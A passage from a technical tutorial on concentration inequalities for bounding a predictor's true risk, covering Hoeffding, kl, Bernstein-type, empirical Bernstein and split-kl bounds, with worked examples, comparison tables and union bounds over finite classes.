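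For the loss of a fixed predictor, every length is 1, V equals n, and

P(L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

This is the exponential bound used in the first section. It ties together the sample size, the margin and the failure probability, so that any two of them fix the third:

| Given | Solve for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n and ε | δ = e^(−2nε²) | 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.05 give δ = 0.0067 |
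| n and δ | ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 give ε = 0.0387 |
| ε and δ | n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) | A margin of 0.01 and δ = 0.05 need 14,979 examples |

Precision is expensive here and confidence is cheap. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, while at a margin of 0.01, making δ ten times smaller takes 11,513 more, however small δ already is. (To bound deviations in both directions at once, replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ).)

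In the running example, with 20 errors in 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true error by 0.02 + 0.0387 = 5.87% with probability at least 95%. Chebyshev's inequality gave a bound of 9.1%.

### The kl inequality

The kl bound does better on the same data, but it takes more work to turn it into a statement about the risk. Fix a predictor with risk p and let c = ln(1/δ)/n. As a falls from p to 0, kl(a‖p) rises from 0 to −ln(1 − p). If it reaches c at some point a*, the tail bound gives

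P(L̂(h) ≤ a*) ≤ e^(−nc) = δ.

If it never reaches c, there is nothing to exclude. So with probability at least 1 − δ, either the empirical risk is above the true one or kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. In both cases

L(h) ≤ kl⁻¹(L̂(h), ln(1/δ)/n),

where kl⁻¹(q, c) is the largest p between 0 and 1 for which kl(q‖p) ≤ c. This is the kl inequality. Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022), in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables in the Unit Interval*, wrote out a proof for losses anywhere between 0 and 1, because people in the field mostly knew the result for zero-one losses.

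The ln(1/δ) is correct only in this one-sided form. The two-sided form needs ln(2/δ), which Foong and colleagues obtain with a union bound over the two tails. Seldin gives the two-sided form with ln(1/δ), stating that kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) reaches ln(1/δ)/n with probability at most δ. A single toss of a fair coin is a counterexample. Heads and tails both give a divergence of ln 2 from 1/2, so with δ = 1/2 the divergence always reaches ln(1/δ). Seldin's upper bounds on the risk use only one side and are unaffected.

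There is no formula for kl⁻¹, but kl(q‖p) increases with p once p is above q, so a binary search finds the answer quickly. In the running example q is 0.02 and the target is ln(20)/1,000, or about 0.0030. Starting from the interval between 2% and 6%:

| Risk tried, p | kl(0.02‖p) | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0063 | go lower |
| 3% | 0.0019 | go higher |
| 3.5% | 0.0039 | go lower |
| 3.25% | 0.0029 | go higher |
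| 3.375% | 0.0034 | go lower |

The answer is now between 3.25% and 3.375%, and halving the interval a few more times gives 3.28%. This is 1.28 percentage points above the observed 2%, a third of the margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

With a zero-one loss, a computer can skip the Cramér-Chernoff step and search for the risk at which the exact binomial probability of 20 or fewer errors is 5%. The result, 2.89%, is a Clopper-Pearson bound. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on research agents in machine learning, describes the kl interval as the Chernoff relaxation of this bound. The exact bound is therefore the better choice for a single frozen classifier, but it requires the number of errors to be binomial, whereas the kl inequality also covers losses that take fractional values.

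### Pinsker's inequality

Hoeffding's bound is the kl bound after one further step, which replaces the divergence with something simpler and smaller. Pinsker's inequality for coin flips is

kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)².

If kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, then 2(L(h) − L̂(h))² is too, so L(h) − L̂(h) is at most Hoeffding's margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The kl bound is therefore never worse than Hoeffding's.

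The proof shows where the loss occurs. Hold p fixed and differentiate kl(q‖p) twice with respect to q. The result is 1/(q(1 − q)), one over the variance of a coin with probability q. The divergence and its first derivative are zero at q = p, so by Taylor's theorem

kl(q‖p) ≥ (q − p)²/(2σ²),

where σ² is the largest variance of any coin with a probability between q and p. Kakade derives several forms of the bound from this inequality. Replacing σ² with 1/4, the variance of a fair coin, gives Pinsker's inequality. That is reasonable when the error rate is near 50%, but between 2% and 4% the variance is never above 0.0384, so Pinsker's inequality understates the divergence by a factor of at least 6.5.

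### Rare errors

A coin with probability x has variance x(1 − x), which is less than x. When the observed rate q is below the true rate p, the largest variance between them is therefore at most p, and

kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p).

This is the form of the refined Pinsker inequality that matters for generalisation. Combined with the kl inequality it gives (p − q)² ≤ 2pc, with c = ln(1/δ)/n as before. Solving the quadratic for p and simplifying, Seldin obtains

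L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2L̂(h) ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

The middle term shrinks like 1/√n, but it is multiplied by the square root of the empirical risk. If the classifier makes no errors on the sample, only the last term remains, and it shrinks like 1/n.

With no errors we can also invert kl exactly. Since kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), or 0.30% for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. This bound is tight, because a classifier with this risk makes no errors on 1,000 examples 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.87%. With 10,000 examples and no errors, the kl bound is 0.03% and Hoeffding's is 1.22%.

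The table compares the upper bounds on the risk for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Errors observed | Hoeffding | Refined Pinsker | kl | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87% | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 20 | 5.87% | 3.69% | 3.28% | 2.89% |
| 100 | 13.87% | 13.05% | 12.48% | 11.70% |
| 500 | 53.87% | 56.07% | 53.86% | 52.65% |

In the last row the refined Pinsker bound is worse than Hoeffding's, because it replaces a variance of about 1/4 with a mean of about 1/2. The kl bound is the best of the three everywhere, so the other two formulas are mainly useful for understanding how it behaves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* gives another approximation, in which the kl margin is about √(4q(1 − q)) times Hoeffding's. For q = 2% this factor is 0.28, while the true ratio is 0.33. The approximation fails when there are no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero.

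The difference is even clearer when losses have a wide range. In the fire alarm example from the first section, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000. If 1,000 examples contain 50 false alarms and no missed fires, the average observed loss is 100 kroner. After rescaling, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expected loss by about 116,000 kroner and the kl inequality by about 9,500. Most of the 9,500 is unavoidable, because 1,000 examples without a missed fire cannot rule out a rate of about one in 330, which alone would cost about 9,000 kroner per example.

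### Sub-Gaussian variables

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses the boundedness of the terms only once, in the lemma. After that it needs only a quadratic upper bound on ψ. A variable X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian if there is a number v, its variance proxy, such that

ln E[e^(λ(X − μ))] ≤ λ²v/2 for every real λ.

The right side is the cumulant generating function of a normal variable with variance v, hence the name. The rest of the proof is unchanged. If independent variables have proxies v₁, …, vₙ, their sum has the proxy v₁ + … + vₙ, and the probability that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most e^(−t²/(2(v₁ + … + vₙ))).

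By Hoeffding's lemma, every variable on an interval of length b − a is sub-Gaussian with proxy (b − a)²/4, which is 1/4 for a loss between 0 and 1. Normal variables are also sub-Gaussian, although they are unbounded. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that several common distributions with heavier tails are not sub-Gaussian. The exponential distribution from the previous section is an example.

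Authors define the class in several ways. Li (2024), in *A Simple Note on the Basic Properties of Subgaussian Random Variables*, shows that the following conditions are equivalent for a variable with mean zero, where the constants C and σ may differ from line to line:

- The tails satisfy P(|X| ≥ s) ≤ Ce^(−s²/(2σ²)) for every s ≥ 0.
- The even moments satisfy E[X^(2k)] ≤ Cσ^(2k)k! for every positive integer k.
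- The expectation of e^(X²/σ²) is finite.
- The moment generating function satisfies E[e^(λX)] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ.

Li's proof is a cycle of implications. Integrating the tail bound gives bounds on the moments. Substituting these into the power series of the exponential bounds the expectation of e^(X²/σ²) by a geometric series, which converges for a large enough σ. The inequality λX ≤ λ²σ²/4 + X²/σ² then bounds the moment generating function, up to a constant factor that a larger σ can absorb when the mean is zero. Finally, the Cramér-Chernoff method turns this into a tail bound.

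Converting from one sub-Gaussian condition to another and back worsens the constants. If the tail condition holds with C = 2, Li's conversion guarantees a variance proxy of only about 4.3σ², so a bound that starts from tails can end up with a margin twice as wide. Other conversions lose less. Leskelä and Zhukov (2025), in *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter*, found the best possible constants for a conversion that textbooks often use. If K is the smallest number with E[e^(X²/K²)] ≤ 2, then the smallest variance proxy is between 0.375K² and 0.693K². A normal variable attains the lower limit, and a fair coin with values −1 and 1 attains the upper one.

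A variance proxy is never smaller than the variance, because ψ(λ) is close to λ²/2 times the variance when λ is small. It can be much larger. For a coin with probability p, the smallest proxy is

(1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p)),

a result from 1998 that Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, credit to Kearns and Saul. At p = 0.02 it is 0.123. That is half of Hoeffding's 1/4, but the variance is only 0.0196.

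The reason is that one quadratic has to cover both tails, and for rare errors the tails are very different. Unusually many errors are much more likely than a normal variable with the same variance would suggest, while unusually few are not. When μ is at most 1/2, no coin with a probability between μ − ε and μ has a variance above μ(1 − μ), so Kakade's inequality gives

P(average ≤ μ − ε) ≤ e^(−nε²/(2μ(1 − μ))),

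which is the normal exponent with the coin's true variance. An empirical risk that is too low belongs to this tail. So the sub-Gaussian property, convenient as it is, discards exactly the information that makes the kl bound good at low error rates.

For some distributions the smallest proxy does equal the variance. Atouani and colleagues prove this for the uniform distribution on any number of equally spaced points. They also study variables that take the values −1, 0 and 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely. The difference between the zero-one losses of two classifiers with the same risk is such a variable. Its smallest proxy equals its variance if −1 and 1 each have a probability of at least 1/6, which here means that at least a third of the examples are misclassified by exactly one of the two classifiers. Below 1/6 the smallest proxy is larger than the variance.

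### Sampling without replacement

Examples drawn without replacement from a finite collection are dependent, as when an auditor checks n different documents from an archive of N. If the collection contains only −1 and 1, for instance, the first draw determines the second. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that for every continuous convex function f, the expectation of f(X₁ + … + Xₙ) is no larger without replacement than with it. The exponential is convex, so the moment generating function of the sum is no larger either, and both Hoeffding's inequality and the kl bound still hold. Seldin gives the intuition that if the draws so far average above the collection's mean, the remaining values average below it, so later draws tend to offset earlier ones.

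### Where the bounds are tight and where they are loose

For fair coins, Hoeffding's exponent of 2ε² per toss is almost the best possible when ε is small, because the exact exponent, kl(1/2 + ε‖1/2), is 2ε² + (4/3)ε⁴ plus smaller terms. The two bounds are close even when ε is 0.3. The probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses is at most 0.165 by Hoeffding's inequality and at most 0.146 by the kl bound. *Simulating quantum circuits with restricted quantum computers* (2025) gives a lower bound that holds for every n. If n fair coins take the values K and −K, their sum is at least t in absolute value with probability at least (2/15)e^(−4t²/(nK²)), as long as t is at most nK/4. The exponent there is eight times Hoeffding's, so the result confirms the quadratic dependence on t but not Hoeffding's constant.

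For fair coins, the remaining improvement is the missing factor that Talagrand restored in 1995. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* describes his result as the first improvement on Hoeffding's bounds.

Hoeffding's inequality can be very loose when the variance is small. The kl inequality fixes this for zero-one losses, whose variance is small whenever errors are rare, but not for losses in general. Seldin gives the extreme case of a loss that always equals 1/2. Its average always equals its mean, yet after 1,000 examples the kl upper bound on the risk is still 53.86%, the same as for 500 errors and 500 correct answers. The bound is loose here because it is derived by comparing the loss with a coin of the same mean, which has the largest variance of any variable on [0, 1] with that mean.

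If the loss takes only a few values, splitting it into zero-one variables helps tighten the bound. Seldin describes this method, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024 as the split-kl inequality. A loss with the values 0, 1/2 and 1 is half the sum of two zero-one variables, one for whether the loss is at least 1/2 and one for whether it is 1. The kl inequality bounds the mean of each, with δ/2 in place of δ because of the union bound. For a loss that always equals 1/2, one variable is always 1 and the other always 0, and splitting lowers the bound on the risk from 53.86% to 50.18%. With many possible values, the union bound loosens the result more, and for a continuous loss the result depends on the choice of thresholds. The more common approach is to include the variance in the bound.

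## Bernstein-type inequalities, which use the variance

Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities bound the cumulant generating function ψ in terms of the variance, so they give tighter margins than Hoeffding's inequality when the loss has a small variance. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1 that has a standard deviation of 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 3.87 percentage points and Bernstein's is 0.87.

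### Bennett's inequality

Let X have mean zero and variance σ², and suppose that X never exceeds b. It may be arbitrarily far below zero. Write the exponential as

e^u = 1 + u + u²g(u), where g(u) = (e^u − u − 1)/u² and g(0) = 1/2.

The function g increases with u. One way to see this is to write g(u) as the integral of (1 − s)e^(su) over s from 0 to 1, since e^(su) increases with u for every positive s. For λ > 0 we have λX ≤ λb, so g(λX) ≤ g(λb) and

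e^(λX) ≤ 1 + λX + λ²X²g(λb).

Taking expectations removes the middle term, because E[X] = 0. Then 1 + x ≤ e^x gives

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²g(λb) = (σ²/b²)(e^(λb) − λb − 1).

The right side is the cumulant generating function of a centred Poisson variable with mean σ²/b², multiplied by b. This scaled Poisson variable also has variance σ², so it is the worst case for a given variance and upper limit. If S is a sum of independent terms of this kind with total variance v, the Poisson transform from the second section gives Bennett's inequality:

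P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(v/b²) h(bt/v)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

Wellner dates it to 1962 and gives a proof along these lines.

*Concentration inequalities using higher moments information* (Light, 2020) extends the argument to higher moments by bounding the moment generating function with the first p moments, for any whole number p. For non-negative variables, p = 1 gives the straight line behind Hoeffding's inequality, p = 2 gives the bound behind Bennett's, and each further moment tightens the bound or leaves it unchanged. The extra moments don't improve the bound for zero-one losses, because every positive power of a variable that is 0 or 1 equals the variable itself, so all its moments equal its mean.

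### Bernstein's inequality

Bennett's inequality is awkward for the same reason as the kl inequality: as *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) points out, no closed formula inverts h, so one cannot write down the margin for a given δ. Bernstein's inequality gives up a little accuracy to get such a formula. For u between 0 and 3,

e^u − u − 1 = (u²/2)(1 + u/3 + u²/12 + …) ≤ (u²/2)(1 + u/3 + u²/9 + …) = u²/(2(1 − u/3)).

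With u = λb, Bennett's bound on ψ for the sum becomes

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²v/(2(1 − λb/3)) for λ between 0 and 3/b.

Putting λ = t/(v + bt/3) into the Cramér-Chernoff bound gives

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2(v + bt/3))).

The loss is small in ordinary cases. For a Poisson count with mean 20 that reaches 40, Bennett's exponent is 7.73 and Bernstein's is 7.50. (A later section covers Freedman's inequality, a version for dependent terms.)

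### Sub-gamma variables

The bound on ψ is useful beyond bounded variables. A centred variable is sub-gamma, with variance factor v and scale c, if

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²v/(2(1 − cλ)) for every λ between 0 and 1/c.

This is the condition for the upper tail; the condition for the lower tail replaces X with −X. The name "sub-gamma" comes from the gamma distribution. *Concentration inequalities for order statistics* (2012) notes that a gamma variable with shape p and scale c satisfies the condition with v = pc², its true variance, and that it satisfies the lower-tail condition with scale 0. *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) records that, for a sum of independent sub-gamma variables, the variance factors add and the scale is the largest of the individual scales.

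To get the margin for a given δ, recall that with probability at least 1 − δ the variable is at most the smallest value of (ψ(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ. Let x = λ/(1 − cλ), which takes every positive value as λ goes from 0 to 1/c. Since 1/λ = 1/x + c, the quantity to minimise is at most

xv/2 + ln(1/δ)/x + c ln(1/δ).

The best x is √(2 ln(1/δ)/v), and the margin is

√(2v ln(1/δ)) + c ln(1/δ).

Solving exp(−t²/(2(v + ct))) = δ for t instead gives a slightly worse answer, in which the linear term can be up to twice as large. For the average of n losses between 0 and 1 with variance σ², c is 1/3 before averaging, and with probability at least 1 − δ

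L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The constant 1/3 is the best possible when v is the variance. In *Optimal Sub-Gamma Scales for Spectrally Positive Infinitely Divisible Laws*, Chen (2026) proves that, for a class that includes Poisson and gamma variables, c must be at least κ/(3v), where κ is the third cumulant, the coefficient of λ³/6 in ψ. For a Poisson variable κ equals the variance, so c cannot be below 1/3. Chen also shows that the non-normal variables for which the sub-gamma bound on ψ is an equality are centred sums of a Poisson number of independent exponential variables with mean c.

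### The two regimes

In the exponent t²/(2(v + ct)), the terms v and ct are equal at t = v/c. When t is well below v/c, the exponent is close to t²/(2v), as for a normal variable with variance v. When t is well above v/c, the exponent is close to t/(2c), so the bound decays exponentially in t.

*Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) describes the same change for sub-exponential variables, which satisfy ψ(λ) ≤ λ²v/2 only while |λ| is below some limit 1/α. Small deviations of a sum come from many terms together, so they look normal, while large ones reflect the most extreme terms. For example, the square of a standard normal variable is sub-exponential, and the average of n such squares differs from 1 by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−nt²/8) for t up to 1, and at most 2e^(−nt/8) beyond.

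In the confidence form, with losses between 0 and 1, the variance term exceeds the linear term once n is greater than ln(1/δ)/(18σ²). If the error rate is 2%, the variance is 0.0196, and nine examples are enough at δ = 0.05. If the error rate is 0.01% and a union bound over a million predictors reduces δ to 0.00000005, it takes about 9,340 examples. The linear term therefore matters mostly when errors are very rare or the class is very large.

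### Bernstein's moment condition

Unbounded variables can satisfy the same inequality if their moments don't grow too fast. Bernstein's condition for a centred variable X with variance σ² is

E[|X|^k] ≤ (k!/2) σ²c^(k−2) for every whole number k ≥ 3.

Under this condition the power series of the exponential gives

E[e^(λX)] ≤ 1 + (σ²λ²/2)(1 + cλ + c²λ² + …) = 1 + λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)),

so X is sub-gamma with variance factor σ² and scale c. If |X| is at most b, then E[|X|^k] ≤ b^(k−2)σ², and because k! is at least 2 × 3^(k−2), the condition holds with c = b/3. This recovers Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables.

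An exponential variable with mean 1 is not sub-Gaussian, but it satisfies the condition with σ² = 1 and c = 1 once we subtract its mean. The average of 1,000 independent variables of this kind exceeds 1 by more than 0.0804 with probability at most 5%, and the linear term contributes only 0.003 of the 0.0804. Pareto and log-normal variables fail the condition for every c because their moment generating functions are infinite at every positive argument.

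The condition is sufficient for the sub-gamma property but not necessary. Chen shows that a version with cumulants in place of moments compares two power series coefficient by coefficient, whereas the sub-gamma property only requires one function to lie below the other.

### Estimating the variance: the empirical Bernstein inequality

When the risk of a predictor is unknown, the variance of its loss usually is too. Substituting the largest possible variance, 1/4, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + ln(1/δ)/(3n), which is Hoeffding's margin plus an extra term. To improve on Hoeffding's margin, one has to estimate the variance from the sample and allow for the error in the estimate.

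Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, do this with the sample variance

Vₙ = (1/(n(n − 1))) × the sum of (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² over all pairs i < j.

For independent losses between 0 and 1 with the same distribution, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2Vₙ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Everything on the right side is computable from the sample. Audibert and colleagues had an earlier result of this form with slightly worse constants.

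The main step in the proof is to show that Vₙ is rarely much too small. Changing a single loss can lower nVₙ by at most 1. The squares of the n possible reductions, one for each example, add up to at most nVₙ multiplied by n/(n − 1). So when the variance is small, no single example has much influence on it. A concentration inequality for functions with this property gives

P(σ² − Vₙ > s) ≤ e^(−(n−1)s²/(2σ²)).

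Setting the right side to δ and completing the square turns this into a statement about the standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

σ ≤ √Vₙ + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

We substitute this upper limit for σ into Bernstein's inequality and give each of the two statements a failure probability of δ/2. The product of the two square roots is at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1), and Bernstein's own linear term adds ln(2/δ)/(3n). Their sum is at most 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), which is the last term of the bound. Six sevenths of that term is there because the variance is unknown.

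In the running example, with 20 errors in 1,000 examples, the sample variance is 0.0196, and the bound is

0.02 + 0.0120 + 0.0086 = 4.06%.

This improves on Hoeffding's 5.87%, but the linear term makes up two fifths of the margin. The sample standard deviation is 0.14, but the proof only guarantees that the true one is at most 0.226, which corresponds to a variance 2.6 times the observed one.

The linear term matters even more for the fire alarm sample in the previous section, where the observed losses hardly vary. The empirical Bernstein bound is about 26,000 kroner, almost all of it from the linear term, while the kl inequality gives 9,500.

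The factor ln(2/δ) also keeps the empirical bound's margin wider than that of Bernstein's inequality with the true variance, even for large n. As n grows, the first margin approaches √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) and the second approaches √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n). At δ = 0.05 the first is 11% larger. Researchers call an empirical Bernstein bound sharp if the ratio of its margin to that of Bernstein's inequality with the true variance tends to 1. According to *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (2025), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas were the first to prove that an empirical Bernstein bound is sharp, which they did for their own bound in 2024. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) extends the approach to unbounded variables, but the user must supply a bound on the moment generating function over some interval around zero.

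### The unexpected Bernstein inequality

Some bounds do not need a separate estimate of the variance. For a nonnegative loss X, e^(−λX) ≤ 1 − λX + λ²X²/2. Taking expectations and applying the Cramér-Chernoff method gives a margin of √(2E[X²] ln(1/δ)/n). This margin has no linear term, but it depends on the unknown E[X²]. The unexpected Bernstein inequality replaces E[X²] with the observed X², with a slightly larger coefficient.

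It rests on an inequality from Fan, Grama and Liu (2013), in *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications*. Let w(λ) = −λ − ln(1 − λ), which is λ²/2 + λ³/3 + …. Then for x ≤ 1 and λ between 0 and 1,

e^(−λx − w(λ)x²) ≤ 1 − λx.

Put X in place of x and take expectations. The right side becomes 1 − λL(h), which is at most e^(−λL(h)), so

E[exp(λ(L(h) − X) − w(λ)X²)] ≤ 1.

Multiplying n independent copies and applying Markov's inequality shows that, for any λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ

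L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + (w(λ)/λ) ŝ + ln(1/δ)/(λn),

where ŝ is the average of the squared losses. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, chose the name because X² has moved outside the expectation. They also proved that no coefficient smaller than w(λ) works for every distribution.

The best λ depends on ŝ, which is random, so we cannot simply minimise the bound over λ after seeing the sample. Mhammedi and colleagues instead try k values of λ (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) and replace δ with δ/k. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, k is 4. In the running example, λ = 1/2 is the best of the four and gives a bound of 3.65%.

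The inequality works well for losses near zero but badly for losses that are large and nearly constant, because ŝ measures distance from zero rather than from the mean. One remedy, used by Mhammedi and colleagues, is to first subtract from each loss the loss of a second predictor trained on a different part of the data. If the two predictors mostly make the same mistakes, the differences are small even when both err often.

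### The split-kl inequality

The difference between the zero-one losses of two classifiers is −1, 0 or 1. If the classifiers agree on most examples, the difference is nearly always 0 and has a small variance. Applying the kl inequality requires rescaling the difference to the interval from 0 to 1, which moves the common value 0 to 1/2, where the kl margin is widest.

*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (Wu and Seldin, 2022) avoids this by splitting a three-valued variable into its excess above the middle value and its shortfall below it. Each part takes only two values, so the kl inequality is nearly tight for it. The upper bound on the mean is the middle value plus the kl upper bound on the mean excess, minus the kl lower bound on the mean shortfall, with δ/2 used for each kl bound. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) extends the method to variables with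 more than three values, using the decomposition from the previous section.

Wu and Seldin compared the kl, split-kl, unexpected Bernstein and empirical Bernstein inequalities on simulated samples of 100 values, each −1, 0 or 1. When −1 and 1 were equally likely and 0 never occurred, the kl inequality gave the tightest bound, followed by split-kl. As 0 became more common, the kl bound became looser than the split-kl and unexpected Bernstein bounds, which stayed close together. In a second experiment, 99% of the non-zero values were 1. Split-kl then matched the best of the others when the probability of 0 was near 0 or 1, and was tighter than all of them when it was about 0.6. In both experiments, the empirical Bernstein inequality was the weakest for most probabilities of 0. The sample size matters here, because the linear term in the empirical Bernstein inequality is already 0.17 for 100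 values on an interval of length 2.

### Comparing the bounds

The table gives upper bounds on the risk for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The first column is the running example. The second has the same average loss of 2%, but the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.04. In the third, 980 losses are 1/2, ten are 0 and ten are 1. In the fourth, the losses are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.74. All the bounds allow losses anywhere between 0 and 1, and split-kl always splits at 1/2.

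| Inequality | 20 errors, zero-one loss | Evenly from 0 to 0.04 | Mostly 1/2 | Evenly from 0.70 to 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 9.07% | 9.07% | 57.07% | 79.07% |
| Hoeffding | 5.87% | 5.87% | 53.87% | 75.87% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4.06% | 2.96% | 51.47% | **72.96%** |
| Unexpected Bernstein | 3.65% | **2.90%** | 55.25% | 79.04% |
| Split-kl | 3.45% | 3.14% | **50.87%** | 74.14% |
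| kl | **3.28%** | 3.28% | 53.86% | 75.38% |

In the running example, Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities give the loosest bounds because both allow for a variance of up to 1/4. A zero-one loss with risk p has variance p(1 − p). If we put that into Chebyshev's inequality and solve for p, the bound drops from 9.07% to 5.12%, which is below Hoeffding's, so using the variance helps more here than using the exponential moment.

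The same substitution explains why the kl inequality gives the tightest bound for zero-one losses. Their mean determines their variance, so the variance need not be estimated separately. Bernstein's inequality with variance p(1 − p) gives a bound of 3.53%, which is already tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound. The kl inequality is tighter still because it uses the exact cumulant generating function of a coin flip, while Bernstein's inequality uses an upper bound on it.

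The differences shrink with more data. For 2,000 errors in 100,000 examples, the margin is 0.129 percentage points for empirical Bernstein and 0.110 for kl. The ratio is 1.17, compared with 1.61 for 1,000 examples.

For other losses, knowing the mean gives little information about the variance. The kl bound depends on the sample only through the average loss, so it is 3.28% in both the first and second columns, although the losses in the second vary far less. In the last two columns it is hardly better than Hoeffding's, because it allows for the variance of a Bernoulli variable with the same mean. Empirical Bernstein does best in the fourth column, where the losses cluster at a point that is neither zero nor the point where split-kl divides the interval.

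One should choose the inequality before looking at the losses. Computing two of these bounds and reporting the smaller is also valid, but only if each has a failure probability of δ/2. In the running example, using δ/2 instead of δ raises the kl bound from 3.28% to 3.45%.

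## Finite classes, the union bound and description length

The bounds so far hold for one predictor, fixed before the sample is drawn. When the class H is finite, the union bound from the first section extends them to a predictor that an algorithm chooses after seeing the sample.

### The gap for a finite class

By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the probability that the empirical risk understates the true risk by ε or more for at least one of the |H| predictors is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

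L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This includes whichever predictor the algorithm returns.

With a million predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the margin is √(16.8/20,000), or 2.9 percentage points. For a single fixed predictor it would be 1.2 points.

This is close to the best possible if the predictors are unrelated. Take a million coin-tossing predictors, like those in the first section, and samples of 10,000 examples. In 5% of samples, the luckiest predictor's training error is more than about 2.7 points below its true error of 50%, so a margin that holds in 95% of samples cannot be smaller than about 2.7 points.

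Validation makes finite classes common in practice. As Seldin points out, someone who trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest validation error is choosing from a finite class made up of the trained models. With 20 models and 1,000 validation examples, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for one model.

The union bound also works with the kl inequality, where ln(1/δ) becomes ln(|H|/δ). If a predictor chosen from a class of a million makes 200 errors on 10,000 examples, the kl bound on its risk is 2.92%, while Hoeffding's is 4.90%.

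### How close the chosen predictor comes to the best one

One may also ask how much worse the chosen predictor is than the best one available. Let h* be the predictor in H with the lowest risk, and ĥ the one with the lowest empirical risk. The excess risk of ĥ is L(ĥ) − L(h*). If every empirical risk in the class is within ε of the true risk, then

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because no predictor in H has a lower empirical risk than ĥ. The argument uses deviations in both directions, so Bousquet and colleagues take ε = √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)). In the example, the excess risk is then at most 5.9 points.

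A small refinement reduces this to 4.3. The predictor h* does not depend on the sample, so the last step needs only a bound for one fixed predictor, whose margin is 1.4 points instead of 3.0.

A larger class may contain a better h*, but it also has a larger ε. The guarantee is therefore best for a class just large enough to contain a good predictor.

### When the chosen predictor makes no errors

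If ĥ makes no errors on the sample, a much better bound is available, and its proof doesn't need Hoeffding's inequality. Fix a predictor with risk above ε. It gets one example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nε).

At most |H| predictors have a risk above ε. By the union bound, the probability that any of them makes no errors is at most |H|e^(−nε), which equals δ when ε = ln(|H|/δ)/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H that makes no errors on the sample satisfies

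L(h) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

With a million predictors and 10,000 examples, the bound on the risk of a predictor with no training errors is 16.8/10,000, or about 0.17%. Certifying that such a predictor has a risk of at most 1% takes 1,682 examples with this bound and 84,057 with Hoeffding's inequality.

The proof does not assume that H contains a perfect predictor. If H does contain one, the algorithm always finds a predictor with no training errors, so the bound always applies.

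Keeping (1 − ε)ⁿ instead of e^(−nε) gives a slightly smaller bound, 1 − (δ/|H|)^(1/n). If one of the million coin-tossing predictors gets all 20 examples right, this bound is 57%, just above the predictor's true error of 50%.

### Between the two rates: the Bernstein condition

The margin in the bound shrinks like 1/√n in general and like 1/n when the empirical risk L̂(h) is zero, because the refined Pinsker inequality gives a margin containing the term √(2L̂(h) ln(|H|/δ)/n), which disappears only in that case. Bousquet and colleagues observe that bounds of this type cannot give a rate between the two, because the risk of the best predictor stays the same as n grows.

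The excess risk can nevertheless shrink faster than 1/√n when the best predictor makes errors, because both predictors face the same examples. Consider two predictors whose risks differ by one percentage point, and 10,000 examples:

- If they always disagree, with risks of 49.5% and 50.5%, the worse one has the lower empirical risk about 16% of the time.
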